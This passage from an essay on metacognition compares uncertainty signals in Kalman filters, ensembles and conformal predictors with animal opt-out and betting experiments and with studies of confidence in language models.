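A Kalman filter's uncertainty estimate, P, affects its next update. If someone raises P and leaves the state estimate alone, the gain rises and the next reading moves the state estimate further. A bare deep ensemble's spread has no such effect, because it could double without changing the averaged answer, and the code just returns both numbers to the user. The same is true of a dropout network. Raising a conformal predictor's cut-off changes the size of its sets, but those sets are the report of uncertainty, and the underlying model's prediction stays the same.

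### What P controls

The error covariance P changes only how the filter revises its own estimate. That seems to be the kind of control that metacognition requires, since Nelson and Narens defined control as an effect on the object level, not on the outside world.

But P may be unnecessary. With constant Q and R, the gain settles at 0.390 after about six readings. An engineer could then delete the formulas for P and fix the gain at 0.390. The simplified filter would return practically the same estimates as long as readings kept arriving. It has no uncertainty signal, so it can't pass the test, but an observer couldn't tell the two filters apart.

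The two filters differ when the gauge misses readings. Suppose it misses ten, and the next reading is 10 cm above the prediction. The standard filter raises its estimate by 7.6 cm, because P grew during the gap. The cut-down filter raises its estimate by 3.9 cm, as it would for any reading 10 cm above the prediction.

P may also have no effect on the controller that uses the filter's estimate. Suppose a pump has to keep the tank at 100 cm, and the penalty for missing is the square of the distance from that level. If the estimate is x and the pump adds u, the expected penalty is (x + u − 100)² + P. The pump can't change P, so the best u is 100 − x whatever P is.

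Now suppose the tank overflows at 110 cm and the owner accepts a 1% risk of overflow. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest safe target is 110 cm minus 2.33 typical errors. That is 107.1 cm in the steady state, but 102.1 cm after ten missed readings. P now affects how much water the pump adds, even though only the owner's objective has changed.

### A rule for declining

In an opt-out task, too, the confidence needed to answer depends on the payoffs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 point and declining earns 0.2. As in Watson's case, a system that is right with probability p expects 2p − 1 points from answering. This is more than 0.2 only if p is above 60%, so the system should answer when its confidence is above 60% and decline when it is below.

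Suppose a deep ensemble labels photographs and earns 1 point for each correct label, loses 1 for each error and earns 0.2 for each abstention. It labels 100 photographs, gets 80 right and scores 60 points. Its members disagree strongly about 30 of the photographs, and the ensemble gets only half of those right. An engineer then adds a rule that makes it abstain when disagreement exceeds a threshold. The ensemble now labels 70 photographs, gets 65 right and scores 60 points on them, plus 6 for abstaining on the other 30.

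The ensemble with the rule scores 66 points instead of 60, and it is right on 93% of the photographs it accepts. It also passes the test for behavioural control, since raising the networks' disagreement about a photograph makes the ensemble decline it. The engineer changed the result of this test from fail to pass with one line of code, without changing the networks.

The rule works only if the engineer sets the threshold well. If the ensemble were right on 21 of the 30 disputed photographs, answering them would earn 12 points and declining them only 6. The engineer therefore needs labelled examples to find the level of disagreement at which accuracy falls below 60%.

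Disagreement is also not quite the right quantity for this task. If every member gives each of two labels a 50% chance, there is no disagreement, so the rule answers, which earns nothing on average, while declining would earn 0.2. The decision to abstain should also depend on the ensemble's averaged probability.

A conformal predictor can use a similar rule and answer only when its set contains exactly one label. Suppose that 60 of 100 sets contain one label, 35 contain two and 5 are empty, and that 10 sets miss the true label. The 5 empty sets are all misses, so at most 5 of the 60 single labels are wrong. The predictor is therefore right on at least 91% of the photographs it answers.

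### Where the system ends

Suppose two hospitals use the same ensemble to read scans. The first hospital's software automatically sends any scan on which the networks strongly disagree to a radiologist. The second hospital's software prints the disagreement beside the diagnosis, and the staff ignore it. Only the first hospital's ensemble passes the test of behavioural control, although the networks are identical. So behavioural control is a property of the ensemble together with whatever is attached to it, and we have to decide how much of that to count as part of the system.

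If we count the people who use a method as part of the system, almost every method passes the control test. A radiologist who sees a high uncertainty estimate and orders another scan is using it to control the diagnosis, but radiologists can do that kind of thing anyway. Similarly, if the system includes an engineer who notices large innovations and resets Q and R, every standard Kalman filter is adaptive. If we count only the part that computes the signal, people fail the test too, since a group of visual neurons can't decline a trial or get better light on its own.

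A reasonable compromise is to count as the system only the parts that run during the task without anyone's help. This includes the code that declines photographs, but not the engineer who wrote it or the user who reads the output. It also fits the flexibility criterion, which excludes changes an engineer makes to the rule. But someone who cares about the whole diagnostic process could reasonably count the hospital as the system.

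Shea and colleagues distinguish system 1 metacognition, which serves control within one agent, from system 2 metacognition, which serves control across several agents. A bare ensemble that reports its spread to a user contributes to control across agents but has no control within itself. In people, system 2 builds on system 1, so this combination is odd. The ensemble still doesn't have system 2 metacognition, because it doesn't choose what to share or work out how to respond to anyone else's report.

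### Hampton's criteria for animals

Researchers can't inspect an animal's cognition the way they can read a program's code, so they have had to decide what behaviour would count as metacognitive. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), Hampton required a primary behaviour that varies in accuracy or efficiency, a secondary behaviour such as skipping a question, and an explicit check that the two are correlated.

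The ensemble with the abstention rule meets these criteria. If we treat the weight the Kalman filter gives to each reading as its secondary behaviour, the filter meets them only in some conditions. In the steady state the weight is constant, so it can't correlate with anything. When readings go missing, the weight grows along with the filter's errors.

These criteria define metacognition by what it achieves, and Hampton stresses that meeting them doesn't identify the mechanism. He separates private mechanisms, which depend on privileged access to one's own cognitive states, from public ones, which use information anyone could observe. For example, to tell whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do for you. But a friend can predict about as well as you can whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology.

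By this test, the error covariance P of a standard Kalman filter is a public cue. Anyone who knows Q, R and which readings went missing can calculate P without access to the filter, much as an observer could predict that a monkey will forget more after a long delay. Ensemble disagreement is closer to private, because finding out whether the members disagree about a new photograph requires running them on it. But it isn't privileged in Hampton's sense, since anyone with a copy of the networks can run them.

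Hampton considers three public explanations for animals' success: cues in the environment, the animal's own outward behaviour, and competition between responses. If responses compete, an animal on a hard trial has no strong tendency to press either answer key, so it is more likely to press the third key, "decline", simply because no other response is stronger. An engineer could build a network that works this way by adding "decline" as an output with a fixed score. The network would decline whenever no label scored higher, with no separate step to evaluate the answer.

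Experimenters can rule out competition by separating the two choices in time. In Hampton's own experiment, rhesus monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test before the test images appeared. If they declined, they got a guaranteed but less preferred reward. They were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they were forced to take. They also couldn't have hesitated over the test images, because they hadn't seen them when they chose. Hampton tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation of this result, but he finds that public mechanisms can explain most of the others.

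In a study by J. David Smith and colleagues, monkeys saw four shapes and then had to either report whether another shape had been among them or decline to answer. Two monkeys declined most often when the shape was new. This made sense for one, which did badly on those trials, but the other did well on them, so its declining did not track its accuracy. Hampton suggests looking at how long the second monkey took to answer, because it may have been responding to its own slowness.

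### Declining without monitoring

An animal could also learn when to decline from reward alone. Suppose a learner keeps an average reward for each response to each kind of dot pattern, and updates it after each trial by the same rule as for the expected drops of juice. With the rewards above, the learner is right 55% of the time on patterns near the boundary, so its average for answering settles around 0.1. Declining always gives 0.2, so it learns to decline those patterns. On easy patterns it is right 95% of the time and its average for answering is about 0.9, so it answers. The learner shows the classic behavior without any signal for uncertainty, because it has learned only which response brings the most reward for each kind of dot pattern.

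Smith's group tried to block this kind of learning by withholding feedback until the end of a block of trials, so that the animals couldn't connect particular rewards with particular patterns. Monkeys still declined the hardest trials. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, responded with simulations in which a simple reinforcement-learning model also accounted for that work's key findings. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, had already concluded that low-level mechanisms were sufficient to explain the data from existing methods, and called for new methods.

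Smith, Couchman and Beran (2014), in *Animal metacognition*, argued that the associative accounts fail because they don't cover performance in every kind of experiment and don't explain why species that presumably learn associations equally well differ in these tasks. Pigeons and capuchin monkeys, for example, are good at learning associations but have done poorly on the tasks. These differences are suggestive, but Hampton warns that species also differ in attention, impulse control and motivation.

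*Formal models in animal metacognition research* also criticises modellers for treating a model's fit as proof of a particular explanation. This is logically right, because a simulation that reproduces the monkeys' choices shows only that they could have used reward learning. But that possibility is enough for Le Pelley to show that the behaviour doesn't establish metacognition by itself.

According to Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2025), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, researchers now agree that low-level associative learning can't fully explain the results, but every existing experimental design still allows some non-metacognitive explanation. *Knowing Ourselves Together* cites experiments in which inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex of rodents and monkeys changed how well their confidence tracked their accuracy without changing the accuracy itself. That suggests confidence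 is computed separately, though the computation could be automatic and learned by simple reinforcement. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, agrees with Smith's group about associative explanations but thinks the group conflates executive control with metarepresentation, and that the two should be studied separately.

We don't have to infer the engineered estimators' mechanisms from their behaviour. The ensemble's rule uses a signal that varies with the networks' errors, which the simple learner lacks. Le Pelley's result therefore doesn't count against the ensemble, but it does mean that passing an opt-out task is poor evidence that an unfamiliar system, animal or machine, has any such signal.

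### One signal and several uses

A system with one fixed rule fails the flexibility criterion. Suppose the penalty for an error rises from 1 point to 3. The expected score for answering is then p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which exceeds 0.2 only if p is above 80%. A rule that still answers at 70% confidence loses 0.2 points on average each time, whereas declining would gain 0.2.

The signal itself may still be suitable for several purposes. Engineers can, and often do, use the same number in different ways:

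| Use | Kalman filter's P | Ensemble's disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | Withhold the level when P is too large | Decline the photograph |
| Seeking information | Take an extra reading | Ask a person for a label |
| Changing strategy | Lower the pump's target | Switch to a slower, better model |
| Reporting | Print a margin of error | Print a warning |

P suits all four because it is an expected squared error, which a rule can weigh against other losses. For example, an extra reading in the steady state reduces the variance by 1 square centimetre, from 2.56 to 1.56. After ten missed readings, a reading reduces it by about 9.5, from 12.56 to 3.03. If running the gauge is worthwhile only for a reduction of at least 5, the filter should take the reading in the second case and skip it in the first.

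Disagreement is less versatile. It is a good signal for requesting labels, but abstaining should depend on the chance of error, whatever its cause. An ensemble may have a 50% chance of being wrong about a hopelessly blurred photograph and the same chance with an unfamiliar one. It should decline to answer in both cases, but a label would help it only with the unfamiliar photograph. The ensemble therefore needs two numbers for these decisions, whereas a person might make both using a single feeling of doubt, if it really is a single feeling.

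### Whether the flexibility belongs to the planner

An engineer has to write a separate rule for each entry in the table. The engineer can avoid this by giving the signal to a planner, a program that receives the possible actions and their payoffs and picks the action with the highest expected value. Given p and the payoffs, the planner calculates the 60% threshold itself and raises it to 80% when the penalty for an error increases, so no one has to rewrite the rules.

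This makes flexibility easy to achieve, but one could reply that the flexibility belongs to the planner, not the estimator. A planner can use any number in many ways. Given the outside temperature, it could decide when to salt a road, turn on the heating or bring in the plants, but nobody would call the thermometer flexible. On this view, we learn nothing about a Kalman filter by adding a planner to it.

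The same argument applies to people. A feeling of doubt doesn't choose by itself between guessing, checking and asking for help; something else in the person does. If a machine's flexibility belongs to its planner, then a person's belongs to deliberation, and the criterion can only apply to the whole system, which raises the boundary problem again.

A signal can also limit what a planner does with it. Suppose the confidence on three photographs is 55%, 70% and 95%, and an error loses 3 points. The planner answers only the last photograph and expects 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.2 points. But if an older rule has already reduced the confidence to one bit, above or below 60%, the planner can't tell the last two photographs apart. Answering them earns 0.3 each on average, which is better than the 0.2 for declining, so it answers both and expects 0.8 points in total. A probability, unlike a yes-or-no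 flag, can serve goals that nobody had in mind when the system was built. So flexibility depends partly on the estimator, or at least on the form of its output.

The planner also passes the reversal test that Shea and colleagues proposed for system 2 metacognition, in which bets start to be rewarded after doubtful choices instead of sure ones. Given p and the new payoffs, it would switch on the next trial. Requiring the system to learn the reversal from rewards would not exclude simple programs, since one that keeps an average payoff for betting at high and at low confidence would learn it too. Few people would credit either program with the kind of metacognition people can report, so passing the test can't be sufficient to show it in machines, even if the test is a good one for rats.

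A planner of this sort cannot take on a goal outside its list of actions and payoffs. If the hospital asks for the scans most useful for teaching students, the planner cannot act on the request until someone turns it into numbers. Flexibility comes in degrees, and it depends at least as much on the range of goals a system can accept as on the number of rules it has.

### Confidence in a whole task

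Some roboticists study machine self-confidence, a robot's own assessment of whether it can competently carry out a whole task. This assessment differs from the uncertainty of a single estimate, though it may be based partly on that uncertainty.

Suppose a delivery robot's Kalman filter estimates its sideways position with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and the robot must pass through ten doorways with 10 cm to spare on each side. If the errors are normal and independent, the robot misses a given doorway about 1.2% of the time, so it gets through all ten with a probability of about 88%. The filter alone can't produce the 88%, because its covariance P contains no information about the doorways. Calculating that probability also requires a map, a plan and a model of how position errors cause collisions.

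A useful assessment would also have to consider whether the map is right and whether the planner has found a good route. Both concern the robot's own parts, and P measures neither. The robot can also do more with the 88% than with P. It can refuse the delivery, pick a longer route with wider doors, slow down to take more readings, or tell the dispatcher the odds. These are decisions about its own conduct, so self-confidence looks more like ordinary human metacognition than an error covariance does.

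However, it is still a prediction about the world, with the robot as one of the objects in it. An outside engineer with the same map and the same figures would also get 88%. In Hampton's terms, the robot's self-confidence may be entirely public, like the psychologist's confidence about the six-year-old's question.

### Would a fixed threshold pass the tests for language models?

Language models can be given goals in ordinary words, so they are natural candidates for using an uncertainty signal flexibly. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the animal tests to models released between early 2024 and August 2025. He wanted to avoid asking the models how confident they were, since they were trained on a great deal of human writing about confidence and could imitate it.

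In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model is given a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming for the pair to get as many right as possible. The prompt shows which of 50 earlier questions the teammate got right. Ackerman had already given the model the same test questions without the game, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong.

The correlation was positive for many models but weak, never exceeding 0.3 after he controlled for the surface features of the questions. For models that return the probabilities of their answers, he also compared delegation with the entropy of those probabilities, and the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models tended to do better. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what either the model or the teammate could achieve alone, by 5.4 percentage points on a set of science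 questions and 8.6 on a set of factual ones.

Ackerman doesn't report how a fixed threshold on output entropy would do, but a rough calculation suggests that the threshold would beat the models. If entropies were normally distributed and a program delegated the upper half, the correlation between entropy and delegation would be about 0.8, before any adjustment for surface features. It would be less than 1 because delegation is a yes-or-no decision, while entropy varies continuously.

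The correlation with correctness would be lower, because the signal is poor. Ackerman measured how often a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one, and found values from 0.5, which is chance, to 0.75. At 0.75, with half the answers right and normally distributed scores, the best threshold gives a correlation of about 0.37. The best model's 0.3 isn't far below that. A threshold would do badly with models in thinking mode, which reason at length before answering, because the entropy of their final answers was so low that there was little variation to use.

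A fixed threshold would fail in one respect, because it ignores the teammate, and virtually all the models delegated more to a better one. But the right rule is hardly more complicated. Answering is worth p and delegating is worth the teammate's accuracy t, so the program should delegate whenever p is below t. If the teammate got 20 of the 50 earlier questions right, the threshold is 40%. Ackerman measures the models' bias with a score based on the distance between p and t. By this score, most results for OpenAI's models showed a significant bias towards answering, and some models hardly deferred even to a teammate with a perfect record.

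So a program of two or three lines would do better than most of the models at the game. The results are still meaningful, because an engineer would have to write those lines for this game, whereas the models received a description of the game in words and had to connect whatever internal signal they have to an arbitrary response. The flexibility test depends on that connection, which a fixed threshold lacks.

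Ackerman's controls mostly address the possibility that the models used no internal signal. He removed the effects of subject, length, the proportion of non-alphabetic characters and, where they existed, human ratings of difficulty. He also asked the models what share of college-educated people would get each question right, and removed the effect of their answers. These cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the models' own record did. Nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation pointed the wrong way. For example, models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

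He also controlled for something like response competition. When a model can either answer or delegate in its next word, strong activity for one of the answers might crowd out delegation without any monitoring. In one variant, the models first chose only between answering and delegating, and saw the question again if they chose to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained. Another variant had no teammate. The models gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and could pass, which is Watson's problem with a threshold of 50%. Results were broadly similar, but decisions followed the apparent difficulty of the question more closely.

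Some errors came from the threshold for delegating rather than the signal, so a model can have a signal that tracks difficulty fairly well and still delegate too often or too rarely. An interim report on the same games, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little.

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, needs a different signal. The model sees a question it has already answered, is told that its answer was wrong, and must give a different one without seeing the original. To succeed, it has to work out which answer it would have given. Entropy doesn't help, because it measures how uncertain the model was, not which answer it chose. A program could pass by finding the most probable answer and giving the second most probable.

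Models sometimes change their answers because the prompt is different, so Ackerman compared each model with itself under a neutral prompt that told it the first answer had been lost. Several models changed their answers more often when told the answer was wrong, but at most about half as often as they should have. He also tested whether the models were choosing at random, choosing implausible answers or adding noise. Only three models, all from OpenAI, did better than they had under the neutral prompt on both sets of questions in a way that none of these strategies could explain.

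Models that did well in one game did not reliably do well in the other. When delegating a question, Grok 3 sometimes volunteered the answer it would have given, and this often matched its original answer. But it didn't change its answers to those questions any more often in the Second Chance Game, so it could report the answer it would give but couldn't use that to give a different one.

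## Whether the estimate carries over to new inputs and tasks

The transfer criterion requires the signal to work on new stimuli or tasks without retraining. For example, if engineers fit a rule for when to decline a photograph using only one kind of photograph, the rule may stop working if the lens fogs over, and it may be useless for X-rays.

### Monkeys that bet on their memories

Experimenters began testing transfer to new tasks because a simple reward learner can pass an opt-out task. If a memory test replaces the dot task, the learner has no average rewards to guide its choices, and it chooses sensibly only after many rewarded trials. An animal that responds to its own uncertainty should choose sensibly from the start.

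Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, tested transfer to a new task with two rhesus monkeys that bet on their own answers. The monkeys first learned to bet on perceptual judgements of line length, the number of items in a display and circle size. Then they moved to a memory task. A monkey saw six pictures one after another, then nine at once, and had to touch the one it had seen before. Before finding out whether it was right, it chose between two icons to bet tokens, which could be exchanged for food. Choosing the high-risk icon earned three tokens after a right answer and lost three after a wrong one, while choosing the low-risk icon always earned one.

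A monkey that is right with probability p earns an average of 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens by choosing the high-risk icon, which is more than one token only if p is above two thirds. A blind guess among nine pictures is right 11% of the time, so betting high on a guess loses 2.3 tokens on average. From the first day of the memory task, the monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

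A rule about lines or circles can't explain why the monkeys' betting carries over to new tasks, but a rule about their own response times might. If monkeys take longer over hard trials of every kind, then "bet high after a quick answer" works in any task. Hampton's criteria exclude cues like response time, which an observer could also see.

Two findings in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* make this explanation less likely. Morgan and colleagues had monkeys bet before the memory test appeared, so the monkeys could not base their bets on how slowly they had answered. Both monkeys had previously learned to bet only after the test. One bet sensibly before the test straight away, and the other did so once the experimenters had eliminated a response bias. Cai and colleagues found that monkeys did not use their response times to judge their answers unless the experimenters disrupted part of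 the prefrontal cortex.

Kornell and colleagues' monkeys also received tokens after each bet, so they could have learned something about the new task during the first day. But monkeys and people still declined the hardest trials when experimenters combined a change of task with delayed feedback.

Some tests keep the task the same but change why the animal doesn't know the answer. Monkeys that had learned to decline memory tests also declined when the experimenters had shown them no picture to remember. One monkey declined appropriately even when magnetic stimulation of its brain had disrupted its memory, and nothing on the screen could have cued it to do so.

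Capuchin monkeys did much worse. They learned to press a third key for patterns of intermediate density, but they rarely pressed a key that meant "uncertain", and when they did learn to use it, the skill had limited transfer to other tests. So a species can learn to press a third key for intermediate stimuli without having an uncertainty signal that carries over to other tests. The capuchins' willingness to take risks may also have hidden an ability to judge their own uncertainty.

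Kornell and colleagues ran a second experiment in which monkeys had to touch four pictures in a fixed order. A monkey could ask for a hint, which put a blinking border around the next correct picture, but then finishing the sequence earned a banana pellet instead of the sweet the monkeys preferred. Over four sessions with the same pictures, the monkeys asked for fewer hints as their unaided performance improved. In the abstract, Kornell and colleagues describe this as seeking knowledge on a need-to-know basis. But the monkeys had to learn to ask for hints, so this result doesn't show that the signal behind their bets carried over to a new use. A learner that tracked its average reward for going without hints on each set of pictures would also have asked for fewer hints over time.

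*Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, an Emory University thesis, reports six experiments that limited the cues an observer could also have used. It calls the results "provisional evidence" that monkeys may use a private cue, such as uncertainty, across different kinds of task. Hampton (2019) is also cautious, writing that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive".

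### A portable method and a portable signal

Engineers can use each of the estimators on almost any problem, but this usually isn't transfer, as the water-tank filter shows. Suppose an engineer moves the filter, with its drift variance Q of 1, to a busier tank where Q is really 9. If the engineer resets Q, the filter settles at a gain of 0.75 and a P of 3, and its reported typical error of 1.7 cm is correct. If nobody resets Q, the filter keeps its old gain of 0.39 and its reported typical error stays at 1.25 cm, but its real typical error is now 2.5 cm.

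The signal didn't carry over, although the method did. Similarly, an engineer can train an ensemble on any data, leave dropout on in any network trained with it, and wrap a conformal predictor around any model. But transfer then depends on the engineer training, tuning or calibrating again each time, which the criterion doesn't allow.

In the busier tank, the squared innovations would average about 2.9 times the value the filter predicts, so an adaptive filter, which re-estimates Q from its innovations, could correct itself. Of all the estimators, it comes closest to adjusting its own uncertainty in a new setting, but only if the setting differs in the quantities it estimates.

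A signal can also be accurate in two tasks without meaning the same thing in both. Suppose classifiers withhold their answers whenever the entropy of their probabilities is above 0.75 bits. If a classifier with two labels gives one of them 70%, the entropy is 0.88 bits, so it withholds an answer that has a 30% chance of being wrong. If a classifier with 1,000 labels gives one of them 95% and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the entropy is 0.78 bits, so it withholds an answer that has only a 5% chance of being wrong.

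A classifier's highest probability can be compared across tasks, since a 70% chance of being right means the same with two labels or a thousand, as long as it is accurate in both cases. A Kalman filter's P is always an expected squared error, but a rule that acts on it has to be set for the units and for how much an error matters. A conformal cut-off of 18 cm can't be used in a system that labels animals. Credibility, the error rate at which a prediction set becomes empty, is on a common scale because it compares each input with that task's own calibration examples, but someone has to supply those examples for every task.

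### Ensembles and dropout on corrupted images

The best-known comparison of uncertainty estimates on changed inputs is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with increasing blur, noise and other corruption. The methods included deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out examples. For instance, dividing the scores 2, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the highest probability from 67% to 51%.

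Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling worked well on clean photographs but badly on heavily corrupted ones. Its constant corrects the overconfidence found on held-out examples, and a network is usually more overconfident than that on inputs it wasn't trained for. Ensembles generally held up best, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. Lakshminarayanan, who worked on the comparison, had helped propose deep ensembles, though later researchers have widely used the comparison as a benchmark.

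The advantage of ensembles depends on the kind of network. In the networks for traffic sensors and other linked data, the copies kept making similar predictions as their errors grew, so they would not warn a user of a change.

A poorly calibrated system can still meet the transfer criterion, which requires only more doubt over wrong answers than over right ones. Suppose an ensemble labels five blurred photographs. It is right on three, with confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and wrong on two, with confidences of 70% and 50%. Its average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident. But if we pair each right answer with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs. This fraction, 0.83, is the area under the curve, or AUC. Chance would give 0.5, so the ensemble meets the criterion. However, the old confidence threshold below which it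 declines to answer would probably be wrong, since the engineer chose it for more accurate confidences.

Monkeys' confidence signals aren't perfect by the same standard either. In an experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues, the contrast of the pictures affected how confident monkeys were in their answers but not how accurate the answers were.

### Conformal coverage when the data change

Conformal prediction's guarantee makes its failure under distribution shift easier to calculate. In the example with 19 calibration photographs, the errors ran from 1 to 19 cm and the cut-off was 18 cm. Suppose the lens fogs over and every error doubles. The interval now contains the true value only when the error through a clean lens would have been 9 cm or less, so coverage drops from 90% to a little under half. The intervals are as wide as before, and nothing in the output shows the change.

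Often the error rate for each kind of input stays the same, but hard inputs become more common. Suppose 10% of the calibration photographs were taken at night. The cut-off misses the true level in 5% of daytime photographs and 55% of night-time ones, which is 10% overall. In winter, half the photographs are taken at night, and the overall miss rate rises to 30%.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, corrects for a change in the mix of inputs by weighting each calibration example in proportion to how much more common its kind of input has become. If night-time photographs become five times as common and daytime ones 5/9 as common, each night-time photograph counts nine times as much as a daytime one. The cut-off then rises until the weighted share of misses is back to 10%. In a test on measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections,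 a deliberate shift lowered the standard method's coverage from 90% to about 82%, and weighting restored it.

Weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration sample. If 10 of 100 calibration photographs were taken at night and those 10 carry half the total weight, the weighted sample is about as informative as 36 equally weighted photographs. The method assumes that the relationship between photograph and water level is the same as before, and that the engineer knows or can estimate how the mix of inputs has changed. It would not help with the fogged lens if the calibration data contained no foggy photographs.

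*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023), by Barber, Candès and colleagues, bounds how much coverage is lost when the data are not exchangeable. The engineer gives each calibration example a fixed weight, such as a larger one for recent examples. For independent data, the loss is at most twice the weighted average distance between each example's distribution and that of the new input. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event.

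Suppose there are 99 calibration examples, and the oldest 50 come from a distribution at a distance of 0.2 from the current one. With equal weights, coverage falls by at most 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, so a 90% target guarantees only 70%. Counting the old examples at half weight raises the guarantee to about 77%, and discarding them restores 90% but leaves only 49 examples. In practice nobody knows the distance exactly, so the engineer has a reason to prefer recent examples but can't rely on a specific guarantee.

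Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the shift, but it needs the correct answer after each prediction. All these repairs therefore use information from the new setting, whether the mix of inputs, a judgement about which examples are still relevant, or the correct answers. None of them requires retraining the model, but a strict reading of the criterion would probably exclude recalibration too.

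| Signal | On changed inputs, with no refitting | In a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman error covariance | Wrong if Q or R has changed, but still grows when readings go missing | Always an expected squared error, in that task's units |
| Ensemble disagreement | Often rises with errors, but not with errors the members share | Scale depends on the number of labels |
| Dropout spread | The same, and generally less reliable than an ensemble | Scale also depends on the dropout rate |
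| Conformal cut-off | Coverage can fall without warning | The cut-off has no meaning, though the coverage rate does |

### How far human confidence is shared across tasks

A test that excludes machines because their confidence estimates don't carry over to new tasks may also exclude people. Human confidence would clearly carry over if one general ability produced it in every task, so psychologists have tested the same people on several tasks to look for such an ability.

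Whether the estimate carries over depends on what a study measures. People differ in their average confidence and in their sensitivity, which is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who always reports 90% and someone who always reports 60% differ in average confidence in every task, but neither has any sensitivity.

Average confidence carries over between tasks. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, 181 people did tasks on visual perception, executive function and two kinds of memory. People who were more confident in one task tended to be more confident in the others, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.39, though the link between visual perception and memory for events fell short of statistical significance. Confidence in one task therefore accounts for about 4% to 15% of the variation between people in their confidence in another.

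Some people may be more confident than others in two tasks because they are better at both. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* controlled for this by adjusting the difficulty for each of its 326 participants until they were right about 71% to 72% of the time in both a perception and a memory task. Their confidence in the two tasks was still closely correlated. This could reflect a general tendency to trust oneself, or only a habit of using the upper end of a rating scale.

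Sensitivity is closer to what the transfer criterion requires, but the evidence on it is weaker. Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues (2018) combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Human Metacognition Across Domains*. People with good sensitivity in one of their senses tended to have it in another, but there was no correlation between perception and memory. The researchers warn that the studies may have been too small to find one. Sensitivity is hard to measure precisely, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If a true correlation of 0.4 shrinks to 0.2 for this reason, a study of 30 people would detect it less than one time in five.

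In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) conclude that human metacognition is partly general and partly specific to particular domains. They summarise brain imaging research suggesting that the front of the prefrontal cortex carries confidence signals specific to one domain, while regions along the midline carry signals common to several.

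These results don't show that people would fail a transfer test, because a correlation across people measures whether those who are best at judging their perception are also best at judging their memory. Everyone could be reasonably good at both even if their rankings on the two differed. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* found something like this in four monkeys, all of which had some metacognitive sensitivity in both a perception task and a memory task. The monkeys showed their confidence by how long they were willing to wait for a reward. However, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that monkeys judged their performance more consistently within a task than across tasks.

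Whether a system passes depends on how demanding the criterion is. If the signal only has to work to some extent on new items, people and monkeys pass, and so would many ensembles on mildly blurred photographs. If a single signal has to work equally well in perception and memory, some human metacognition may fail, although nobody would conclude that a person who judges their eyesight well and their memory badly lacks metacognition of their eyesight.

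### Confidence in language models

Language models are a useful test because one model answers questions on almost any subject. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, argue that it will become increasingly urgent to know which of a model's metacognitive abilities are general across domains. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, still list this generality among the points on which human and machine metacognition may differ.

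Steyvers and colleagues measured transfer by training models to state their confidence. They asked a model each question several times and recorded how often its most common answer came up. They then checked how often answers with that level of consistency were correct, and used this to set a target confidence. If eight of ten samples agreed, and such answers were right 60% of the time, the target would be about 60%. They trained the model to give its most common answer along with the target. They separately trained it to say which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

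The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia, and the test questions came from three new sets. The table gives the AUC of the confidence OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini stated in individual answers.

| New questions | Before training | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
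| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training to rate answers helped on new subjects, but the gains (0.04 to 0.06) were much smaller than on subjects used in training (0.11 to 0.24). The gain on law, one of the new subjects, was not statistically significant. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank for medicine and law. It grew from 0.10 to 0.18 for popular misconceptions, though this increase was not statistically significant.

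Training models to compare their confidence on different questions did not improve their confidence ratings for single answers, and training them to rate answers mostly did not improve their comparisons. This is strange by human standards, since a person who is 80% sure of one answer and 60% sure of another can say which they are surer of. Steyvers and colleagues infer that the models learned two separate routines instead of two ways of expressing one signal. The models may also have one signal, with training changing only how well they express it in a particular format. Training on both tasks improved both skills in GPT-4.1-mini, but only rating in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

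### Whether broader training would be enough

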